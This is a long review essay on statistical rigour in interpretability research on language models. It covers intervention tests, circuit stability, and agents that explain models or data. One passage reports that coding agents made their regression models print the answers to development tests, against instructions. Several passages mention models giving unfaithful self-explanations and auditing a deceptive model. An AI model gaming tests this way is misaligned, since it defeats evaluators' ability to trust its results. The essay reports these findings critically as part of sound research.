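This formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, but in practice people watch the results come in and may stop when the results look good. Asiaee proposes intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. In the experiments, one version of these intervals needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler one. The researcher may also concentrate on suspected failures, as long as each result is weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. When Asiaee applied this approach to Mary and John circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

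These intervals apply only to the kind of sampling that produced them. In one kind of test, the researcher swaps each variable of the proposed explanation with some probability. Asiaee notes that a probability of 0.1 tests the explanation under mild changes and 0.5 tests it under severe ones, so results at the two settings support different claims. Defenders of interventions therefore already accept that claims about behaviour need some statistics. The remaining dispute is over how many changes to the study those statistics should cover.

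### States that no input produces

Critics can also object that patching puts a model into states it never enters in normal use. This is clearest when the patched values are zeros or random noise. Interchange interventions seem safer because each swapped value is one that the part actually takes on some input, and Geiger and colleagues limit their tests to such values. However, the resulting combination of values can still be unusual.

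One of their own examples illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs True only if both are 1. The network stores the inputs in two neurons, but each neuron holds a blend of both, like coordinates on a graph whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | False |
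| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | False |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | True |

Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and wants to swap in the first input from (1, 0). The algorithm would then have two 1s and output True. If the researcher copies neuron 1, the neurons hold 0.94 and 0.94. Each value occurs in normal use, but no row of the table contains the pair, and the network outputs False. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the first input. If the researcher instead tilts the axes back, swaps the first input and tilts them again, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the network outputs True.

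In a real model the researcher does not know the tilt. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it by looking for the rotation under which swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. This makes the test less likely to reject a true account in which a concept is spread across many neurons. But the freedom to choose a rotation also means that the search may find a match when the account is false.

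The general reply is that experiments often create unnatural conditions on purpose. Biologists breed mice without a particular gene to learn what the gene does, and it doesn't matter that such mice are rare in the wild. Experimenters separate things that normally occur together to find out which of them is responsible for an effect.

This is convincing evidence that a part can affect the output, but less convincing evidence of how the model normally produces it, because an unusual state may activate processes that are otherwise idle, as happened with the backup heads. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar worry about steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations to change its behavior, for example to make it more polite. The pattern may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't use when it is polite without steering. An intervention is therefore better evidence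 about normal operation when it leaves the model in a state that some real prompt also produces, and when the explanation drawn from it also predicts what happens on unaltered prompts.

### Where an average hides failures

An IIA of 78% could mean that an account is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues, including Geiger, try to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They connect two inputs whenever swaps in both directions give the predicted results, and look for large groups in which almost all pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

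One of their tests used a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They proposed that a certain location stored the final answer, and IIA was about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, those where "A and B" was false and those where it was true. The location turned out to store C, which always equals the final answer in the first group but not in the second.

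The 78% was misleading. A, B and C were each true half the time, so if a location stores only C, the wrong account ("it stores the final answer") will still correctly predict the results of about 81% of random swaps. Li and colleagues recovered the whole formula, including the order in which the model evaluated it, by repeating the procedure on the parts they had not yet explained.

They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, on lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The account was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of prompts were connected. The account worked well for the first three statements and the last one but badly for the six in between, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by hand. On new prompts, a classifier that used only the position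 picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used the model's internal features reached 98%.

However, a high score within a group can provide almost no evidence for an account. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for where the model stores a city's language. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the answer, so even a location with no influence on the answer could score well. Li and colleagues rightly count this result as a failure of the account. The 2021 study partly guarded against this problem by requiring each set of examples to include at least one swap that changed the predicted answer.

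Dividing the inputs answers the objection about averages, but it also requires some of what the Berkeley group asks for. A researcher who draws the boundary after seeing the results can always exclude the failures. Li and colleagues guard against this by testing the boundary on new inputs, which is effectively a predictive check. They acknowledge that a person must first choose the task and the account, and that they tried the method mostly on accounts with a single variable.

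### Woodward and changing background conditions

Much of this work rests on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. This condition is easy to meet, since a head whose direct effect on the output is −2.5 on one prompt satisfies it even if its effect on every other prompt is zero.

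*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) presents Woodward's account of explanation as resting on ideal interventions and invariance, which is the tendency of a relation to keep holding as conditions change. Geiger and colleagues cite his later work, along with that of David Lewis, on causes whose effects are stable when background variables change. A spark that starts a fire only in a dry forest with a strong wind is a cause of the fire, but "sparks start fires" is a poor guide to other forests. Geiger and colleagues connect this stability to causal abstraction, because an algorithm that leaves out most of a network's variables is a good description only if those variables can change without disrupting the relations it keeps.

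For an attention head, the background is the rest of the prompt and the activity of the rest of the model. On the interventionists' own theory, then, a head that supports the right name in many templates explains more than one that does so in a single template. Interventionists therefore cannot dismiss tests on new templates as an import from sciences with messier data, and they must concede the case for varying the data (**D** in Yu and Kumbier's notation).

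Interventionists do not accept the case for varying Λ, the method of analysis, because a different search algorithm or cut-off changes the list of heads that a researcher writes down, but nothing in the model. They can add that how a circuit was found does not matter if it passes direct tests. Even if a researcher guessed the 26 heads, swaps on new prompts would show whether the guess was right. This is a strong argument against treating an unstable search as a refutation, but it depends on the direct tests being able to reject wrong circuits. If two rival circuits both pass, an unstable search may be the only sign that the tests have not shown which is right.

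## The case for rebuilding interpretability around language models

The Berkeley group and the defenders of interventions disagree about tests, but both mostly test fixed descriptions of a model, written by specialists for other specialists. In their 2024 position paper, Singh and colleagues argue instead for explanations that large language models write in ordinary language and can answer questions about. They say this lets interpretability aim to explain more complicated things to more people.

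The paper's five authors (Chandan Singh, Jeevana Priya Inala, Michel Galley, Rich Caruana and Jianfeng Gao) all gave Microsoft Research as their affiliation, but two of them had worked with Bin Yu, so the paper is not an outsider's attack on the Berkeley view. Singh had been publishing with Yu since at least 2019, and Gao had written a 2023 paper with both of them on using language models to describe the parts of other language models in words.

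### What a sentence can carry

Much of the earlier work explained a model's output with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that influenced the output most. For the Mary and John sentence, a map might highlight all three names. This shows the reader where to look, but not the rule that the model discards the name that occurs twice. An explanation in words can state that rule in as much or as little detail as the reader wants. The reader can then ask a follow-up question, such as why the model did not choose "John".

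Singh and colleagues cite interviews in which decision-makers, including doctors and policymakers, strongly preferred explanations in the form of a dialogue. This is weak evidence that dialogue works better, because, as they warn, people's opinions of an explanation may not translate into better results. They also cite a review in which adding explanations ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful. They recommend testing whether people do better at a real task when they have the explanation.

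The argument also rests on scale and access. A researcher can study the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, but nobody can inspect every unit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for an explanation in words, without the weights that circuit methods need.

### Explaining data as well as models

The paper's definition of interpretation comes from the statistical tradition. Singh and colleagues paraphrase, for language models, a definition that Murdoch, Singh, Kumbier, Abbasi-Asl and Yu published in 2019 for machine learning in general. Under this definition, interpretation is the extraction of relevant knowledge about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model", where "relevant" means useful for a particular problem and audience. For example, a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs a different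 explanation from a programmer who wants to use some generated code.

Because the definition includes relationships in data, it covers dataset explanation, which means using a language model to describe patterns in data. In one example, researchers fit a model that has a separate curve for each feature of a dataset, such as a patient's age. They then give the curves to a language model as lists of numbers and have it identify the surprising ones. The researchers use the fitted model only to learn about the patients. The argument that a model is a fixed object therefore doesn't remove the need to check stability here, because another sample of patients might produce different curves.

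Another method in the paper, iPrompt, searches for a short instruction that describes a pattern in a dataset. It then checks whether a language model given this instruction can predict the data accurately. If the check uses cases not used in the search, it is the kind of predictive check Yu and Kumbier ask for.

Singh and colleagues identify reliability as the bottleneck for every explanation that a language model writes. They are mainly concerned about hallucination, meaning explanations that are wrong or have no basis in the evidence. They also point out that a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the substance of the answer, which is instability in the Berkeley group's sense. They widen the subject without rejecting stability or claiming that dataset-level statistics is obsolete. A revised version, *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, adds that an interpretation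 must be faithful to an underlying process as well as understandable, and that such interpretations rarely come with theoretical guarantees.

Neither version proposes a pass mark. Singh and Gao came closer to one when they worked with Yu's group again on a test for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a task by themselves. In that test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex received eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs real data with research questions. The agent answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

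The researchers then tested five changes that should not affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, shuffling the names, opening the question with a confident claim that the answer was "yes", and doing the same with "no". They ran each version 20 times, giving 100 scores per dataset. They collected another 100 after shuffling the values within every column, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

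One check asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The other compares the two sets of scores:

overlap = ∫ min( f_real(x), f_shuffled(x) ) dx

f_real and f_shuffled are the distributions of scores on real and shuffled data. Their overlap ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the agent responds more similarly to real data and noise. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

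Five datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for the other six, although a single run might have produced one. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was already "no". The sixth, a dataset on schools, is more worrying because its average was 55.8, reliably above 50, but the overlap was 0.28, so the agent's answers on real data were not clearly distinct from its answers on noise. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

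An agent could pass both checks and still be wrong. If it overlooked the same confounding factor in every run, it would keep answering "yes" on the real data, and shuffling would remove the misleading pattern along with any real ones.

### Regression models written for another model to read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, also change who the explanation is for. They expect agents to take over much of data analysis, and argue that agents should have statistical tools whose output they can easily read. The study concerns regression models, which predict a number from the columns of a table. Language models write, read and grade the work, but the study does not try to explain what happens inside them.

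A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) writes a new kind of regression model, including the description it prints of itself. Automatic tests score how well the model predicts on 65 datasets and how readable that description is. The agent looks at the scores, edits the code and tries again, often more than fifty times.

To score readability, another language model, GPT-4o, reads only the printed text and answers questions about what the regression model will do. This measures simulatability, the degree to which a reader of an explanation can predict a model's behaviour. In one example, the researchers generated data from y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with x₂ as an irrelevant extra column. An ordinary regression model printed:

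y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

For x₀ = 2 and the other inputs at zero, the right answer is 5.97. GPT-4o could answer direct questions like this one, but failed when it had to find the input that would produce a target output, even though the equation contains enough information for both.

The researchers wrote 200 such tests. They used 43 to guide the coding agents and held back the other 157, along with 16 extra datasets to check the predictions. Nine runs produced 467 new models, some of which combined accuracy and readability better than any of the 16 existing methods in the comparison. One new model, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, the strongest predictor among the existing methods, and passed 71% of the held-out reading tests, compared with 17% for TabPFN.

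Some coding agents had made their models print the answers to the 43 development tests, although the instructions forbade it. Those models scored much lower on the held-out tests, without which they would have looked unusually interpretable.

Singh, Tan and colleagues also changed which language model served as the reader. Scores from GPT-4o correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The search was less stable, as three runs with the same agent and nearly the same prompt differed about as much as runs with different agents or different amounts of reasoning. This instability matters less for a tool than for a scientific finding, because users can test the finished models directly.

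BLADE tested whether the models are useful. Four agents analyzed 13 datasets with and without a package of ten of the new models, and GPT-4o graded each analysis against one by human experts. With the package, average scores rose by 8% for Codex, the strongest of the four, and by 73% for the weakest, GitHub's Copilot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pointing the agents to two existing packages in the same words made little difference, so the prompt's wording does not explain the gains.

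In the reading tests, GPT-4o was the reader, and a computer could compare its answers with known numbers. In the BLADE test, it graded analyses for correctness, completeness and clarity. Singh, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may be biased, but add that having the experts' analysis for comparison makes its task easier. Its grades are evidence that an analysis resembles what experts wrote, which is weaker than evidence that the analysis is right. The coding agents had also worked throughout their search to make text that GPT-4o could use, so a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

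The reading tests have a less obvious weakness. HingeEBM prints a single slope for a feature but predicts with a more complicated function. The slope is easy to read partly because it leaves out that complexity. It may be accurate enough on the simple artificial data in most of the tests but misleading on messier data.

### Agents as circuit explainers

The closest equivalent for the internals of language models is to give an agent a circuit and ask it what each part does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six published circuits, including the one for Mary and John, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could patch activations, see which words a head attends to, and write new prompts to test its ideas. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions.

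The agent appeared competitive with the human experts. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. To find out whether the agent used its experiments, they mixed increasing amounts of noise into the results. Accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory cannot fully explain the agent's accuracy. At lower noise levels, accuracy barely fell, either because the agent relied on memory or because it could still see the pattern through the noise.

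The published answers were not entirely reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave that token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The judge would mark down an agent that disagreed with the label, perhaps unfairly.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They used this to score how well heads had been grouped, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Mary and John circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03, with large differences between runs. By this measure, the agent did better than chance but usually worse than the experts. The test does not assess the agent's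 descriptions of the groups.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory problem by using 84 small artificial circuits whose 163 parts have known functions. Its agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes what it does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, HyVE can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds. The paper also tries HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way.

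| Model running HyVE | Right category for a part | Right description of the task | Code that ran without errors | Parts of the Llama circuit explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. One of the five categories contained 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would have scored 44%. The last column covers only one circuit, but it is a reason not to rely on artificial benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the artificial tasks best but did worst on the real model, where it often assumed that a part helped produce the answer because its activations correlated with the answer.

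Two language models graded the written descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample that people also graded, agreement between the model and human grades was 0.76 for the parts and 0.80 for the tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a human grader when it is given the right answer, but it would not have one for a circuit that nobody has explained before.

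A judge that reads only the final answer also cannot tell whether the agent tested it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Its descriptions of the tasks were right as often as HyVE's, about 77% of the time, though it did worse on individual parts. Newer models will probably write better code, but they may also be better at guessing a circuit's function without testing it.

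### Explanation as a conversation

In these studies, the agent explains another model and then stops. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) want a model to help people understand the model itself over many turns of conversation. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative, tracks what the user knows, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the model. They call older methods, such as circuit analysis, "inspective".

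One of their examples is chess. Earlier work had taught grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a tutor that works out which ideas a player already understands, sets puzzles just beyond that level, and answers questions. They would evaluate it by testing whether the player can recognise the concept in new positions. For a chatbot, they would test whether the user can predict which answers the chatbot will rate as good. Both tests check a person's predictions.

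Stability is harder to define, because the user's replies are part of the method. Two users will ask different questions and receive different explanations, and even the same user might have a different conversation the next day. Kim and colleagues concede that this makes it exceptionally difficult to reproduce results or run controlled comparisons. They suggest using language models in place of human users during development, and ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check. A stability standard could reasonably require different users to come away making similar predictions about the model, but not to have the same conversation every time.

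### When a fluent explanation is false

A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, as it writes anything else, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind its earlier answer. A chatbot asked about the Mary and John sentence could correctly say that Mary receives the drink because John is the one giving it. This explains the sentence well, but the chatbot could say it without any information about its own attention heads.

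Singh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They cite one study in which models gave convincing explanations that were inconsistent with their answers to related questions, and another in which the explanation sometimes did not support the model's answer, even on simple tasks. Kim and colleagues write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do," and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but cannot teach its rules.

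Singh and colleagues reply that researchers can tie explanations more closely to evidence. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so that the reasoning can influence the answer. Researchers can then alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which intervenes on text instead of activations. A model can also retrieve documents and show which ones it used, or check its own explanation in a second step. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of such explanations still varies. Self-checking seems the weakest of these remedies, because a model may repeat its original mistake when it checks. Altering the reasoning gives better evidence of whether the written steps matter, but it can miss influences that the model never wrote down.

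Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour, and that inspective methods may better suit high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for deception. They also suggest combining the two approaches, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would alter a model's activations while asking it to explain what had changed, and a deceptive model would have to keep its account consistent with what they could see. They report no experiment testing this proposal. Even if it worked, the evidence would come from the interventions, and researchers would still need to test the model's account.

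The reply is more convincing for datasets than for models. If a language model reports a pattern in medical records, an analyst can look for it in new records without trusting the language model. If a chatbot reports how it reached an answer, researchers have to test whether the report predicts its behaviour on new prompts, or intervene on its activations, which outsiders with only a text interface to a frontier model cannot do.

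## Whether foundation models make dataset-level statistics obsolete

A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on a broad collection of data and then uses for many different tasks. Frontier language models are all of this kind. Statisticians usually ask how much a result would change with another sample of data, and the most literal way to ask this about a foundation model is to imagine training it again on another sample of text. Almost nobody can do that with a frontier model. Someone might therefore argue that such models leave this kind of statistics with nothing to study:

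1. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and there is too much of it to resample.
2. Users set tasks by writing prompts, so a task has no fixed dataset.
3. Researchers cannot retrain the model to see which findings would change.
4. One set of weights serves every user, so it does not matter what another training run would have produced.

The conclusion would be that interpretability researchers can stop asking how their findings depend on data.

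The main sources of these premises do not draw that conclusion, so the full argument is a reconstruction. The first three premises are based on Singh and colleagues, who observe that a language model's training data are often unknown or inaccessible, that prompting is the most common way to use one, and that many models are too large to run locally or are available only through a company's text interface. They treat these facts as practical obstacles.

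The closest thing to the fourth premise is in a 2020 essay on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, which Trott (2025) quotes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Olah and colleagues wrote that if circuits mostly fail to recur from one network to another, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". This is a fallback plan for a disappointing outcome, and it assumes that the models will keep changing.

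### Secret data and open-ended tasks

Secrecy about training data rules out some studies. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's behaviour, and nobody can calculate them without the documents. An outsider who suspects that a chatbot repeats a falsehood because of certain web pages cannot check this directly.

However, most circuit studies do not use the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated their own sentences. Other researchers can resample that dataset by generating more sentences or writing new templates, even though OpenAI's training data is secret.

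A task set by prompts has no official dataset, but anyone who makes a claim about such a task has some range of prompts in mind, and can write that range down and sample from it. Prompting arguably makes statistics more necessary, because some properties of a model can't be seen in any single answer. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of prompts that differ only in whether a person has a man's or a woman's name. Each description the model writes may look unremarkable, and the bias appears only when many are compared. Zheng, a statistician at Columbia University, also suggests a classroom exercise in which students repeatedly ask a chatbot for 30 random digits. Over many answers, they would find that some digits, such as 7, come up too often and that the model avoids repeats.

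A better version of the objection is that the range of prompts keeps changing. People learn what a chatbot is good at and change what they ask, so last month's prompts may be a poor guide to next month's. Zheng describes this feedback between users and models as a reason to study them statistically. Still, a finding about "what users ask" needs a date, and somebody has to repeat the test later.

### What retraining could show

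Cost and closed weights prevent outsiders from retraining a frontier model, but researchers regularly retrain small ones. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 language model designs from scratch, 50 times each for designs with up to eight layers and five times each for those the size of GPT-2 small. A conference abstract, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that researchers retrained with different random starting weights, data orderings and data subsets. Retraining on different subsets is impossible according to the argument. The retrained models gave different distributions of outputs, which grew more alike as training went on. This comparison of outputs does not settle whether the models work the same way internally.

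Trott considers the objection that most developers release neither alternative training runs nor intermediate versions of their models, which is a real obstacle for larger models. Trott replies that a question is still important even if it is hard to investigate. This seems right. If nobody can check whether a finding would recur in another training run, the claim that it would is unsupported.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns the weights that people use. Suppose a company could retrain its chatbot 100 times on resampled data, and 95 of the copies contained no circuit for deceiving users. The deployed model could still be like the other five, and results from the copies could not refute a finding about it. Resampling the training set is therefore the wrong test for a claim about one deployed model, and would be even if the data were public and computing were free.

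This argument has two limits. First, Zheng points out that deployed weights do not stay the same, because developers keep updating their models and adjusting them to human preferences. Second, some researchers study a model to learn about its training data, and for them other training runs matter a great deal. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit inside it might look like an explanation of the disease, but if the circuit disappears when the same team retrains the model from another random start, it probably reflects that one training run and is weak evidence about patients.

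### PCS without the training set

The Berkeley framework never required resampling a language model's training data. Rewolinski and Yu suggest perturbations such as replacing one country's health database with another's and changing the prediction algorithm. For chatbots, they advise rewording the prompt and trying several models. They expect the details of this advice to become outdated within a few years, but the principle behind it to stay the same.

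This is good evidence that the framework adapts to language models, although Rewolinski and Yu were not writing about circuits. That difference matters for one of the two checks, the comparison across models. If three chatbots agree that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, their agreement supports the claim about the drug but is not evidence of how any of them produced its answer. A researcher who wants to explain one model's internals should vary the prompts, and bring in other models only if the explanation is meant to cover them.

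Zheng extends all three PCS principles to language models, also mainly for teaching, and none of the extensions involves the training set. Predictability concerns whether the distribution of a model's answers matches the quantity the user wants. Computability includes knowing limits that the chat window doesn't show, such as how much earlier text the model can take into account. Stability means changing the prompt, the model or the settings and seeing which conclusions still hold.

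### Four scopes of a claim

A claim determines its population, the full set of cases it is about, and a fair test samples from that population. Relatedly, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. The table sorts claims about a model by how broadly they apply.

| Scope | Example | Changes the claim must survive | Changes it may ignore |
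|---|---|---|---|
| One output | This head raised the score of "Mary" on this prompt | A repeat of the same intervention | Other prompts, later versions, new training runs |
| One model over a stated range of prompts | These heads choose the name in sentences of this type | New prompts and templates from the range, other corrupted inputs of the same kind, another search method for the same effects, a slightly different cut-off | Prompts outside the range, later versions, new training runs |
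| Later checkpoints or fine-tuned versions | The model will still choose the name this way after an update | The changes for one model, repeated on the versions the claim covers | New random starts, resampled training data, unrelated models |
| Models of this kind | Language models choose the name by discarding the repeated one | New random starts, data orders and training samples, and every size and family the claim covers, each tested on new prompts | Which numbered head does the work, models outside the kind |

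The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let e(x, θ) be the effect of an intervention on prompt x in a model with weights θ. The four claims are then about:

- one output: e(x₀, θ₀)
- one model: the average of e(x, θ₀) over prompts x in the range P
- later versions: the average of e(x, θₜ) over P, for each later version t
- models of this kind: the average of e(x, θ) over P and over all models θ in the kind Q

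Only the claim about one output involves no average, so a researcher can calculate its quantity completely. The other claims need a sample unless the population is small enough to test in full, as it was for Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network. Full testing is impossible for future versions of a model, which do not exist yet, and for Q, which includes models that nobody has trained.

More prompts cannot make up for a lack of models. If a researcher tests m independently trained models on n prompts each, the variance of the estimated average is

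σ²(models) ÷ m + σ²(prompts) ÷ (m × n)

where σ²(models) is how much the true effect varies between models and σ²(prompts) is how much it varies between prompts within a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 1 logit between models and 2 logits between prompts. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts leaves a standard error of about 1.0 for the claim about all models, nearly all of it from the first term. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each takes a tenth as many runs and brings the error down to 0.32. For a claim about the one model alone, the first term drops out and the same 10,000 prompts give an error of only 0.02.

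This calculation explains why both sides can feel they are right. Someone who studies a single deployed model can ignore variation between training runs and still get a very precise answer about that model, but the same data provide almost no evidence about language models in general.

### One output

Defenders of interventions do not need statistics for a single prompt. They must still specify what else stays fixed, but that is a matter of definition, which more prompts would not settle.

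"One output" has to mean either the scores the model computes or one text it wrote. Zheng notes that if a user asks a chatbot for a joke about dogs in two separate conversations, the jokes will probably differ. A claim that an intervention makes the model's jokes ruder is therefore about a distribution of jokes, even when the prompt never changes. A researcher can instead take one recorded joke and calculate exactly how the intervention changes the probability of those words, but the result applies only to that joke.

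The exact number also does not mean that the head is the only possible cause. Joshi and colleagues observe that patching may show that one set of parts is enough to shift the output, even though another set would have worked equally well. Researchers can look for such alternatives on a single prompt by running more interventions, but they should not write "the mechanism" until they have done so.

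### One model over a range of prompts

An exact result on one prompt can fail on a prompt that looks equivalent. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a fact stored in a model, but the old answer came back when they paraphrased the question. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how often circuits carry over between variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit was faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits carried over, and in seven neither did. Those seven included variants of the Mary and John task in all three models tested.

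This is strong evidence that a claim about a task needs to be tested on a sample of the task's variants. It is less clear what should count as a failure. Pairs of circuits that carried over in both directions had a median Jaccard index of 0.54 for their shared edges, and pairs that carried over in only one direction had 0.55, so the researchers could not have used edge overlap to identify which pairs worked both ways.

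*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes different circuits that appear to do the same thing. The task is to copy an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D" and some other text, the model should follow "A B C" with "D". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the public dataset used to train Pythia, a family of open models, and searched for circuits separately in each band. They also used a control set with a natural mix of common and rare tokens. They found 75 circuits across five model sizes.

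Circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different edges from circuits for common ones, but this probably doesn't mean that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. Edges that the search had found in only one frequency band also helped with tokens from the others, and repeated searches within the same band also gave different edges. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers tried their tests on small models that used two mechanisms for two rules, the tests detected the difference. They acknowledge that they could have missed very small effects, or specialisation inside a single head.

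The two studies changed different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the form of the task and varied only how common the tokens were, which may be why its circuits carried over so well. Neither study needed to retrain a model. Both support testing a circuit on other prompts from the range, since comparing edge lists would have exaggerated the differences in the copying task.

### Later checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

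*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a finding can outlast changes to a model. The researchers followed circuits for four simple tasks, including the Mary and John task, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained each model on 300 billion tokens and released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

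Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant throughout.

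Tigges and colleagues divided the algorithm for the Mary and John task into three steps to find out whether it had changed too. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that currently passed a test for each role and measured how much of the relevant effect on the name gap came from those heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, with no dramatic shifts when heads replaced one another.

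After more training, a claim about particular heads would therefore have failed. A claim about the three steps would mostly have held, although at a share of 50%, parts outside the account produce half of the measured effect. The lists of parts also changed less in larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" could change considerably even late in training.

Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models on tasks that small models can do. They did not study fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to specialise a model or improve its behaviour. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning often strengthens a model's existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. This suggests that an old explanation may still apply after fine-tuning,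 but developers may fine-tune a model precisely to remove a behaviour, and they cannot infer from a general tendency whether they succeeded.

When the updated weights are available, researchers can rerun the interventions and predictive checks on them to see whether an explanation still holds. To support a forecast that it will hold after future updates, they would need a record of how similar explanations fared in a sample of earlier updates, including the kinds of update they expect.

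### Models of the same kind

To make a finding about many models, researchers need a way to recognise the same thing in each. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in the fourth layer of a small Pythia model track noun phrases. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in a retrained copy. The researcher could still claim that some heads in every copy track noun phrases, or that these heads develop at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar parts, or have weights with a similar geometry. Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

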